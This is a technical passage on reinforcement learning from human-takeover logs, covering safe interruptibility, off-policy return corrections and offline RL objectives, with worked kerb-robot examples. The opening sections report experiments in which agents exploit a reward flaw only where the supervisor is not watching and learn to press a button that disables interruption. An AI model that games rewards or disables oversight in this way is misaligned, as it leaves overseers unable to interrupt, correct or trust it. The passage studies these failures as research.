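In their oversight task, the agent first chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the job earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the agent does the real job, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives a reward of −3.

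All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward with supervisor | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 1.2 |
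| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa find the policy with the highest autonomous value, and the supervisor keeps catching them exploiting a flaw in the reward. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it moves to where nobody intervenes and exploits the flaw there. Evolution strategies maximise the team value, and the resulting policy behaves well in simulation but exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

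A second experiment uses a small grid task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), built to test safe interruptibility. The agent has to pass through a corridor where an interruption stops it half the time, but it can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between pressing the button and not pressing it, probably because the step size stayed fixed.

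These results contradict the common rule that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy algorithms respond to them, because both versions of Sarsa are on-policy in the usual sense.

### Storing the proposed action with the human's outcome

Choosing the right a′ does not help if the log records the wrong a. Suppose the software stores the proposed action with the reward and next state that the human's action produced. At g = 0.9, the log then pairs Push with a reward of 1 in 36 cases and −1 in 4, so Push's estimated value is 0.8 instead of −1. Drawing the next action from π now gives Short a value of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, which is also the value obtained by using the executed next action with a correct log.

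The robot would still prefer Wait in this case, but a better rescue could make it prefer Push. If the overseer replaced each stopped Push with a manoeuvre worth 1.3, the value of Push estimated from the log would be 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.07, and the robot would learn to push because pushing brings help.

This mistake is easy to make because the proposed and executed actions are the same in ordinary reinforcement learning. Before Leike and colleagues could test Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, on the corridor task, they had to change their code so that Rainbow updated on the action the interruption forced instead of the one Rainbow proposed. With this change, Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

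Storing the proposed action is correct when the override will still be there after training. The team value is then the right goal, and the overseer's reaction is part of the environment. The same applies to a worn motor that sometimes fails to carry out commands.

Langlois and Everitt test this with a bottle of whisky on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drink the whisky because they ignore the random moves, just as they ignore the interruptions in the corridor. The other two algorithms avoid it. If the log recorded the actions the agent chose, rather than the random moves that replaced them, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would avoid it too.

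If a robot has both a temporary overseer and a permanent motor fault, the log should store the command after any human override but before the motor distorts it. This separation isn't always possible. Langlois and Everitt note that an override can count as part of the environment only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state. A supervisor who tests the whole policy in simulation doesn't meet this condition.

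### Several learners and deleted steps

A robot that works alongside other learning robots can also become biased when humans take over those robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over to brake, except when the car behind is too close. The rear car can learn to follow dangerously closely because this keeps the front car moving quickly.

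Q-learning still works if each agent sees the actions of all the others, because the outcome depends only on the state and the combined action. It may not work if agents see only their own actions. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each earn a reward of 1 when they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time, so that it chooses 0 in 5% of rounds. If a human also forces it to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, it chooses 0 in only 0.5%. The first agent's average reward for choosing 0 then falls tenfold, though neither agent's policy has changed.

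El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when any of them is interrupted and deleting the interrupted steps. In the example, the remaining rounds again contain 5% zeros. Deleting single steps is safer here than deleting whole assisted episodes from an average of returns, because a one-step update compares outcomes only for the same state and action.

Deleting interrupted steps is valid only if, given the state and the actions, the interruption is independent of the outcome. According to the paper, removing every step that leads to a particular state makes the agent learn as if it can't reach that state. Human overseers can cause this problem by reacting slowly. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it pushes, the overseer takes control after seeing the slip, and the software labels the Push itself as interrupted. Deleting these steps would leave only the successful Pushes.

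### What changes with neural networks

The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa assume a finite table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment, but nobody can run that agent on a robot. A robot that sees through cameras needs a neural network, in which an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

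Sharing parameters can make a bootstrapped target unstable. Suppose a value function with one parameter, w, assigns w to state A and 2w to state B. A always leads to B, B ends the episode, and all rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is further from 0 than w, so each update at A pushes w away from 0. Each update at B pulls it back five times as strongly.

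In complete episodes, A and B appear equally often and w shrinks to 0. Suppose instead that the overseer takes over at B in 90% of episodes and the software discards human-controlled steps. The buffer then holds ten steps from A for each step from B, and w grows without limit. This happens even if the human always takes the action the agent would have taken, so correcting the action probabilities would not help. Either keeping the human-controlled steps or using weights that correct the state–action frequencies would prevent the divergence.

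Many systems compute their targets with a delayed copy of the network to make learning steadier. In this example, a delayed copy doesn't stop w from growing. If the network fits the buffer fully before each change to the copy, w grows by about 29% per change.

Even when learning is stable, the values the network learns depend on the mix of states in the replay buffer (the stored steps from which the algorithm samples its updates). Suppose the robot drives on after the kerb, and the network cannot distinguish the roadway after a Push, worth −1, from the pavement after a Wait, worth 1. At g = 0.9, the buffer has 4 roadway states for every 46 pavement states, so the network gives both a value of 0.84. In autonomous episodes, the ratio would be 40 to 10 and the fitted value −0.6. The mix of states therefore brings the team value back into the estimate, even though the algorithm uses the right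 actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and warned that a network may overfit the states that interruptions lead to. They suggested sampling more often from steps long after the last interruption, but did not test the idea. Such sampling would reduce the share of states that follow a rescue, but it couldn't add the roadway states that the overseer prevented.

### Returns that cross a takeover

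One-step targets are also slow. If a robot gets its only reward at step 200, a one-step update first changes the estimate for the last step, then the one before it, and so on. Many systems therefore add up several logged rewards before using an estimate:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n Q(s_{t+n}, a′).

Multi-step returns bring the executed actions back into the target. For Short, the two-step return is the reward at the kerb, which averages 0.84 in the log whichever a′ the algorithm uses. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step returns in Rainbow for this reason. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which meant it was responding to the altered actions.

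Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form for correcting such returns. For each step, they compute the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the one-step target and the current estimate:

δ_t = r_t + γ Σ_b π(b|s_{t+1}) Q(s_{t+1},b) − Q(s_t,a_t).

The update for the first state and action is then the average of

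δ_0 + γ c_1 δ_1 + γ² c_1 c_2 δ_2 + …

Each coefficient c, called a trace, sets how much later errors change the earlier estimate. The first error has no coefficient because the executed first action needs no correction. The last column below shows the average estimate for Short after one full update, with g = 0.9, all estimates starting at 0, and λ, an optional extra discount, set to 1.

| Method | Trace c | Guaranteed to converge | Short after one update |
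|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | For any π and μ | −0.6 |
| Q(λ) | λ | Only if π and μ are close | 0.84 |
| Tree-backup | λπ | For any π and μ | 0.12 |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) | For any π and μ | 0.12 |

Importance sampling is correct on average after one update, but its products of ratios have the variance problem described earlier. The other methods need a second update. Once the estimates for Push and Wait are correct, the errors at the kerb average zero and all four methods give −0.6. In longer tasks, Q(λ) is guaranteed to converge only if λ is small. With the kerb's two policies and a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee requires λ below 0.007, which makes the method almost a one-step update.

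Retrace caps each ratio at 1, so products of ratios can't explode. Munos and colleagues prove that learning converges to the agent's own value function for any trace between 0 and π/μ. Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and longer traces can shrink it faster. Clipping here slows learning but does not bias the final values, because each δ uses the agent's own next action. The guarantee covers finite sets of states and actions, so it does not extend to neural networks (*The Reactor*, 2017).

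Retrace still needs μ, and therefore a model of the gate and the human policy. Tree-backup needs only π, but it cuts the traces even when the agent acts alone. If the agent chooses evenly among four actions, only about 0.1% of an error propagates back through five steps. Tree-backup also needs discrete actions, because the probability density of a continuous motor command can exceed 1.

*TBQ(σ)* (2019) points out that the two methods are the same when the target policy is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action it rates highest. The trace is then 1 if the executed action is the greedy one and 0 otherwise. This requires no model of μ, but every exploratory action ends the return.

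Retrace also can't restore a trace after cutting it, as *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) emphasises. Suppose an episode contains a Wait with ratio 0.217 and later a Push with ratio 10. Retrace caps the second ratio at 1, so the product is 0.217 and it passes back 22% of the later errors. Capping the product instead of each ratio gives min(1, 2.17) = 1, which passes back all of them. The paper proves convergence for methods whose traces depend on the past, including capping the product.

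### V-trace and its truncation level

Some algorithms learn only a value for each state, V(s), without separate estimates for actions. They need a weight even for a single step, because the estimate for the kerb averages over whatever actions the log contains. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed V-trace for this case. Its target for state s_0 is

V(s_0) + Σ_t γ^t (c_0 … c_{t−1}) ρ_t [r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)],

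where ρ_t is the ratio π/μ capped at ρ̄ and each c is the same ratio capped at c̄. The second cap affects only the speed of learning. The first changes the answer, because V-trace converges to the value of a policy that chooses actions in proportion to min(ρ̄μ, π).

At the kerb with g = 0.9 and ρ̄ = 1, this policy gives Push a weight of 0.08 and Wait 0.2, so it pushes on 29% of visits.

| Cap ρ̄ | Share of Push in the evaluated policy | Estimated value of the kerb |
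|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 67% | −0.33 |
| 10 or more | 80% | −0.6 |

With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace removes a little over a quarter of the bias, which is enough to make the robot choose Long at this gate. V-trace still ranks Short above Long if g exceeds 0.9375, compared with a threshold of 0.75 without any correction.

Espeholt and colleagues designed V-trace for a system in which many copies of an agent collect data while a central learner updates the policy. The copies lag a few updates behind the learner, so the ratios usually stay near 1 and a low cap does little harm. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) describes V-trace as very successful in "mild off-policy learning settings". The setting is no longer mild when a human stops nine Pushes out of ten, because that creates a ratio of 10.

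### Cutting at the control boundary

A simpler method needs only the control flag. It adds up rewards while the agent is in control and stops at the first state where the human takes over. The target combines this sum with the agent's estimated value for that state.

This cut removes the bias if the overseer decides from the state or the recent history. It does not remove all of it if the overseer reacts to the proposed action, because the steps that remain are a filtered sample. At the kerb, 72% of visits end in a takeover and get the agent's correct value of −0.6. The other 28% keep their logged rewards, and most of these are Waits. The average is 0.72 × (−0.6) + 0.20 − 0.08 = −0.31, so the cut removes about 80% of the bias.

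The same cut removes the rest when used in the form proposed by Munos and colleagues. In this form, c is 1 for steps under the agent's control and 0 for human-controlled steps, and the update adds up the errors δ instead of the rewards. Once the estimates at the kerb are correct, each δ there is zero whichever action survived the filter, and Short gets −0.6. The convergence condition also holds because, given the state and action, the average trace is the probability that the agent was in control, which never exceeds π/μ. The method does not require knowing the gate.

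The returns remain useful if takeovers are not too frequent. An overseer who takes control with probability 0.05 per step leaves autonomous stretches of about 20 steps, and the algorithm can carry rewards back through each stretch in one update.

Inside a human-controlled segment, the method falls back to one-step targets, which value each human action as if the agent took over right after it. Suppose an operator frees a jammed gripper in three movements, after which the agent usually succeeds. If the agent would succeed only 20% of the time when taking over after the first movement, that movement gets a value of 0.2 on a task with a reward of 1. This value is correct for the current agent, and it rises as the agent learns to make the other two movements itself.

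## Pessimistic and behaviour-regularised objectives

A bootstrapped target needs a value for the action the agent would take next, even if the overseer has never allowed that action. A table leaves that value at its initial setting, but a neural network extrapolates from other states and actions, and its estimate can be far off. Pessimistic objectives counter this by lowering the estimates for poorly covered actions, while behaviour-regularised objectives keep the policy close to the logged actions.

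### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state–action pairs that are missing from the data. They name two related causes. Next-state probabilities estimated from a small log are inaccurate, and training fits the most common pairs best, even if the current policy prefers others. Reweighting the training steps helps only with the second.

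The errors can go in either direction, but an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will favour those that are too high. Suppose the overseer always blocks ten motor commands, each worth −1, and the network's estimates for them are right on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of the ten estimates then averages −1 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 1.31, more than the 1 that Wait earns. The target for the previous step uses this figure, so the error spreads to earlier steps. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how such errors compound until the policy is poor or learning collapses.

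An agent that learns online normally corrects its overestimate of an action by trying the action and getting a low reward. Offline reinforcement learning has no such correction because it uses a fixed dataset. A supervised agent is online, but at g = 1 it gets no correction for Push either.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to maximise a value network. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Training on expert data also failed, because the agent soon moved to actions the expert had never taken. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where standard algorithms scored below the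 policy that had collected their data.

### Deriving the conservative penalty

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss. For one state in a table, with y(a) as the bootstrapped target for action a, the loss of conservative Q-learning (CQL) is

α [Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Σ_a μ(a|s) Q(s,a)] + ½ Σ_a μ(a|s) [Q(s,a) − y(a)]².

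The first sum lowers the values of actions the agent would choose, and the second raises the values of logged actions. The last term is the ordinary squared error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(s,a) is zero:

α [π(a|s) − μ(a|s)] + μ(a|s) [Q(s,a) − y(a)] = 0.

Dividing by μ(a|s) gives

Q̂(s,a) = y(a) − α [π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1].

The ratio is the importance weight, but CQL never calculates it. CQL needs only logged steps and actions drawn from π, so it requires no model of the gate or the human policy.

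At the kerb with g = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the estimates are:

| Action | π/μ | Change | If Push earns −1 | If Push earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.217 | +0.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

When Push earns −1, the estimated value of the kerb for the current agent is 0.8 × (−1.9) + 0.2 × 1.08 = −1.30, which is 0.70 below the true value of −0.6. This reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence between π and μ, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. The divergence is the average squared importance weight minus 1, or 8.04 − 1 = 7.04 at the kerb, so the estimate is reduced most in states where importance weighting is noisiest.

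The estimate for Wait is above its true value of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound only for the policy's average value in each state, not for every action.

### When the takeovers were needless

In the last column of the table, the overseer is wrong to stop Push, which is the better action. The log contains the correct reward for Push, but CQL still ranks it below Wait. Because this overseer never chooses Push, the ratio for Push is 1 / (1 − g) and the penalty is α × g / (1 − g). The penalty depends on how often the overseer stops Push, not on the reward for Push, so pessimism preserves the overseer's mistake. The penalty is 0.1 at g = 0.5 and 9.9 at g = 0.99.

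The penalty shrinks as the agent learns to push less, so training does not end with these estimates. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL finds the policy that maximises return minus a penalty for diverging from μ. With α = 0.1, that policy pushes on 26% of visits and averages 1.13 at the kerb. The supervised team earned 1.04, so the algorithm has improved on its data. But the original agent, which pushed 80% of the time, would have earned 1.4 if the overseer had left it alone, so training has made the agent worse.

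A smaller α would help here. With α below 0.02, the learned policy always pushes. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed to offset sampling error falls as the log grows, so a large log allows weaker pessimism. No α helps at g = 1, because the derivation divides by μ and assumes every action has some probability in the data.

The version that Kumar and colleagues test most replaces the average under π with a soft maximum over all actions, so the penalty is largest for the action with the highest current estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a Push worth 1.5 settles at 0.99 and the estimate for Wait at 1.04, so Wait still wrongly ranks above Push, though by a small margin.

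### Three objectives that stay near the data

TD3+BC, introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), changes only the policy update. TD3 is a more stable relative of DDPG, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating logged actions. The policy maximises the average over logged steps of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the executed action and π(s) is the single action the policy would take. The value function has no penalty. As *SelfBC* (2024) sets out, its target uses the policy's own next action plus a little noise, and the lower of two value estimates.

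The squared term pulls the policy towards the average executed action. Suppose the robot's command at the kerb is a speed, with 0 for Wait and 1 for Push. At g = 0.9, the average is 0.08, so the robot would almost stop. At g = 0.5, it is 0.4, so the robot would creep over the kerb, which neither the agent nor the overseer ever did.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about unlogged actions at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use three losses:

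- The state value V(s) minimises the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. 
- The action value Q(s,a) minimises the average of [r + γ V(s′) − Q(s,a)]².
- The policy maximises the average of exp(β [Q(s,a) − V(s)]) log π(a|s).

With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions that are better than V, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the log. If Push earns 1.5, V at the kerb is 1.04 for τ = 0.5, 1.22 for τ = 0.9 and 1.45 for τ = 0.99. IQL's value function can therefore reflect the high value of a rare Push, so it depends less on the overseer's judgement than CQL's does.

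The policy step reintroduces some of that dependence because it imitates logged actions, and only 8% of them are Pushes. The new policy's probabilities are proportional to μ(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a)). It pushes on 28% of visits with β = 3 and on 93% with β = 10.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, use the same kind of policy step with simpler values. Their method, AWR, maximises the average of

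exp([R − V(s)] / T) log π(a|s),

where R is the return from that step on, V(s) is a value function fitted to the returns in the buffer, and the temperature T sets how strongly good returns count. The returns are the team's, so AWR credits the agent with the overseer's rescues. With T = 1, one update on the kerb log raises the probability of Short from 50% to 58%.

In this example AWR also copies the rescue, and the probability of Push falls to about 1%, so choosing Short is no longer a mistake. The objective fails when the agent can copy the approach but not the rescue, which may require precise movements that the network can't reproduce. The agent then learns to enter situations it can't get out of.

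Peng and colleagues extend their derivation to a buffer filled by many past policies, but each of those policies produces whole episodes. The result applies to takeovers only if we treat each version of the agent, together with its overseer, as one policy.

| Method | Next action in the value target | Behaviour to stay near |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | The agent's own | All executed actions, through π/μ |
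| TD3+BC | The agent's own | The executed action at each logged step |
| IQL | Close to the best logged action | Executed actions, weighted by estimated advantage |
| AWR | Executed actions, through logged returns | Executed actions, weighted by logged advantage |

In their standard form, all four methods ignore who chose an action.

### Whose actions to stay near

If the log records whether the human or the agent was in control, other choices of reference data are possible. The next table applies one rule at the kerb with g = 0.9, making the new probability of each action proportional to its share of the reference data times exp(2 × its estimated value).

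| Reference | Push in the reference | New share of Push if rated −1 | New share if rated 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All executed actions | 8% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Human steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's executed steps | 29% | 0.7% | 52% |
| Agent's proposals | 80% | 7% | 92% |

If Push is worth 1.5, a high figure in the last column is good, because the agent has overcome a needless takeover. If Push is worth −1 and the network has overrated it, the same figure is the rate of serious mistakes. The choice of reference therefore depends on whether we trust the overseer or the value function more.

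Staying near the human steps protects best against overrated actions, but it also leaves the most gaps, because there is nothing to stay near where nobody took over. The human steps may also be poor. *ROVE* treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality because such robots are hard to control remotely. Gao and colleagues distinguish protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover the task, and an agent that stays near the withdrawals learns to back away.

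Operators hesitate or make abrupt adjustments around a handover, which adds noise to the data. A baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) imitates only human-controlled steps and filters out the actions around the switch. This kind of imitation uses no value function.

Using the agent's proposals instead of its executed steps removes the overseer's filtering, but it also removes the protection against extrapolation error, because at g = 1 the rule would keep the agent near an action that nobody has observed.

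The usual choice is to use all executed actions as the reference, which near danger is close to using the human steps alone. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) stores interventions as ordinary off-policy data and reports that they concentrate the buffer on boundary states and recoveries, such as parts binding during insertion. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) keep free exploration and human takeovers in separate buffers for simulated driving, which leaves the choice of reference open.

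### One penalty for narrow and broad states

Takeovers make the logged actions more varied in some states than in others, but a single α has to suit every state. Where the overseer intervenes often, nearly all logged actions are alike. Elsewhere the log contains the agent's full range of exploration, including many poor actions.

Suppose the network wrongly rates Push at 2 and Wait at 1 at the kerb, where the log still contains 8% Pushes. On the open pavement, the agent has tried four directions equally often, and one is better than the others by 0.1. The policies that maximise estimated value minus α times the chi-squared divergence are:

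| α | Push at the kerb | Best direction on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 34% |
| 1 | 12% | 26% |

The setting that keeps the robot off the road also makes it wander almost at random on the pavement, and the robot goes into the road under the setting that lets it walk straight.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, using a maze with narrow corridors, where the logged actions agreed, and wide rooms, where they varied and were mostly unhelpful. CQL and AWR stayed too close to the logged actions in the rooms and never reached the goal. With weaker constraints, they hit the corridor walls.

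To measure unevenness, Singh and colleagues divide the policy's divergence from μ in each state by that state's share of the data and take the square root. They then average the squared difference between pairs of states. When this average is large, even the best α allows little safe improvement over μ. A policy can differ greatly from μ in every state and still score low, because the measure depends only on differences between states.

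ReDS uses a support constraint, which keeps the policy to actions that occur in the data but lets it choose freely among them. It does this by changing which actions' estimated values CQL pushes down. Half of the downward term still comes from π, and the other half comes from a second policy trained to find logged actions with low estimated value, so bad actions no longer gain from being common in the data.

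They tested it on simulated four-legged robots in mazes. In the noisy datasets, the randomness of the actions varied by region, and in the biased ones, the actions in each region were systematically skewed towards certain choices. The spread of the divergence across states was 18 in the noisy datasets and 9 in the biased ones, compared with 2 in the standard datasets.

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
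|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS helped most on the noisier data and scored lower than CQL on one biased dataset. Two earlier methods based on support constraints scored 0 throughout. Each figure averages only three runs, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint of each method by testing it in the maze. Picking checkpoints this way for a supervised robot would require repeated trials without the overseer.

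At the kerb, when Push is useful and worth 1.5, ReDS can reverse CQL's mistake. With α = 0.1 and a second policy based on the true values at a temperature of 0.5, the learned values are 1.08 for Push and 1.04 for Wait. Most of this correction comes from halving the weight on π, since ordinary CQL with α = 0.05 gives 1.05 and 1.04. A support constraint also does little to protect against an overrated Push at g = 0.9, because an action that makes up 8% of the data is within the support.

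Another approach is to reweight whole episodes. The simplest version imitates only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. Singh and colleagues report a total score of 491.8 for this method over six standard locomotion datasets, compared with 295.9 for imitating every episode.

Selecting episodes by return in a takeover log also selects for human help. At g = 0.9, 36% of all kerb episodes contain a takeover, compared with 78% of those with the top return of 1. Lin and colleagues describe a different scheme, Sirius, which reweights experience using takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusted the robot.

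### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees for these methods are relative to the logged data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, Q-learning restricted to logged actions does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state. Kostrikov and colleagues show that, as τ approaches 1, IQL's values approach the best that logged actions can achieve. For CQL, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's return is at least μ's return minus a margin that shrinks with more data and widens as the learned policy moves away from μ.

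For takeover data, the behaviour policy μ includes the overseer. In the original kerb example, the guarantee therefore compares a policy that runs without help with the team's 0.72, not the agent's 0.0. This is stronger than a guarantee of improvement over the old agent.

Behaviour regularisation depends on the log containing everything the overseer reacted to. In the variant with cars that the sensors miss, the team earns 1 on every visit to the kerb, and the log shows Push on 40% of visits. A policy that matches these frequencies incurs no penalty because it doesn't diverge from μ. But it pushes regardless of whether cars are present, and earns 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 per visit on average.

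Singh and colleagues describe the usual measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, as an upper limit on the ratio of how often a policy visits any state–action pair to how often that pair appears in the log. With visits counted per episode and g = 0.9, this ratio is at most 2.2 for a policy that takes Short and Waits. For a policy that takes Short and Pushes, it reaches 25, and at g = 1 it is infinite. The data support strong conclusions about the first policy. If Push were the better action, the algorithm would not be guaranteed to find it at g = 1.

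### When offline learning beats imitation

Imitation needs no value function, so it avoids extrapolation error. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that imitation can do poorly when a dataset mixes expert and irrelevant behaviour, while offline reinforcement learning can combine useful segments from several imperfect episodes. In a takeover log, these segments could be an agent's good approach and a human's good recovery.

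Kumar and colleagues' results show how much the data matter. Scores are normalised so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

| Data | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping, expert only | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopping, random and expert episodes | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Medium maze, routes to be combined | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Pen in a robot hand, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Same task, demonstrations plus data from an imitating policy | 56.9 | 39.2 |

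CQL gains most when good and bad episodes are mixed or when no single episode shows the whole solution. With expert data it gains almost nothing in this test. The results on human data are less clear. A variant of CQL scored 55.8 on the demonstrations, but imitation did better on the dataset in the last row.

Unfiltered imitation is also a weak baseline. Imitating only the best tenth of episodes scored 491.8 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 486.1 for TD3+BC, 500.6 for IQL and 523.5 for CQL. Singh and colleagues explain that many episodes in these datasets already have high returns. Baseline scores also vary between papers. Kumar and colleagues report an imitation score of 11.3 on one walking dataset, while Singh and colleagues report 107.5, so it is safer to compare methods within one paper.

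Each episode in a log of random and expert episodes has a single controller. The benchmark gains may therefore not carry over to a takeover log, where control changes mid-episode.

Few studies directly compare CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on real takeover logs. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a robot hand with human takeovers, compares its method with a frozen imitation policy, a system that learns without interventions and a reinforcement learner that accounts for takeovers. None of these baselines is CQL, IQL or TD3+BC.

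### Relaxing pessimism during online training

Most supervised robots keep collecting data, so pessimism that suits the first log can later limit the agent. Offline-to-online methods start from a fixed dataset and then adapt to new experience. *Improving TD3-BC* proposes a relaxed policy constraint for this purpose. Kostrikov and colleagues report that IQL keeps improving with online interaction after offline training.

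*Value as Memory* (2026) summarises several other approaches. RLPD trains on a mix of offline and online samples, Cal-QL calibrates an offline value function before fine-tuning, and Warm-Start RL begins online learning with replay data that preserve the pretrained behaviour. The paper's own robot system combines demonstrations, past intervention data and current experience.

All of these methods rely on online experience to correct the value function, and takeovers can prevent that. If α falls on a fixed schedule while the overseer still stops every Push, the penalty disappears before there is any evidence about Push, and extrapolation error returns. It is safer to relax the penalty for each action according to how often the robot has carried it out. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed to offset sampling error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving α takes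 four times as many observations. At g = 0.9, the robot must propose Push ten times, on average, for each Push recorded in the log.

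## Human-controlled segments as demonstrations or as experience

The pessimistic objectives above treat a logged action the same way whoever chose it. If the log marks who was in control, an algorithm can treat human-controlled segments separately. It has four options:

- Discard the segment, so that its steps enter no loss.
- Imitate it, by adding −log π(a|s) to the loss for each human action a. Minimising this makes the agent more likely to do what the human did.
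- Use it as experience, by adding the usual value loss [Q(s,a) − (r + γ Q(s′,a′))]², with a′ drawn from π.
- Do both, by training Q as in the third option and choosing the policy that maximises Q plus λ log π(a|s) over the human actions, where λ sets the strength of the imitation.

| Treatment | Assumption about the human's skill | Assumption about the moment of takeover | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
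| Discard | None | Unrelated to the outcome, given the state and action | Few or no steps from states where the human was in control |
| Imitate | Human actions are better than the agent's | Takeovers happen wherever the agent needs help | The human's mistakes and habits |
| Experience | None, if rewards and next states are correct | The log contains whatever the overseer reacted to | Poor estimates for actions the overseer never allows |
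| Both | As for imitation, in proportion to λ | As for experience | A pull towards human actions, even inferior ones |

Imitation takes the human's action as the right answer. To a value learner it is one more action that somebody tried, and the reward shows how good it was. Suppose Push is the better action at the kerb, worth 1.5 against 1 for Wait, but the overseer still stops it 90% of the time. An agent that imitates the takeovers always Waits. A value learner gets four Pushes per hundred episodes, each worth 1.5, and learns to Push. An agent that does both maximises

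1.5p + (1 − p) + λ log(1 − p),

where p is its probability of pushing. The best p is 1 − 2λ, so the agent pushes on 80% of visits with λ = 0.1 and never with λ at 0.5 or above.

Discarding the human-controlled segments leaves gaps in the training data, though it seems the most cautious option. If the overseer takes over whenever the gripper jams, no remaining step starts from a jammed gripper. Training on the step that caused the jam still requires a value for the jammed state, which the network has to extrapolate from other states. Early in training, the discarded segments may also contain every success, which would leave the agent with no rewards to learn from.

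### Imitating only the takeovers

HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is the standard method for imitating takeovers. It modifies an older algorithm, DAgger, in which the robot carries out the expert's action with some probability at each step and the learner's action otherwise. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the controls feel laggy to a human expert, who then gives worse corrections. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the learner enters an unsafe state, steers back to safety without interruption and then returns control. The method adds only the expert's actions during these recoveries to the training data and discards the learner's own steps.

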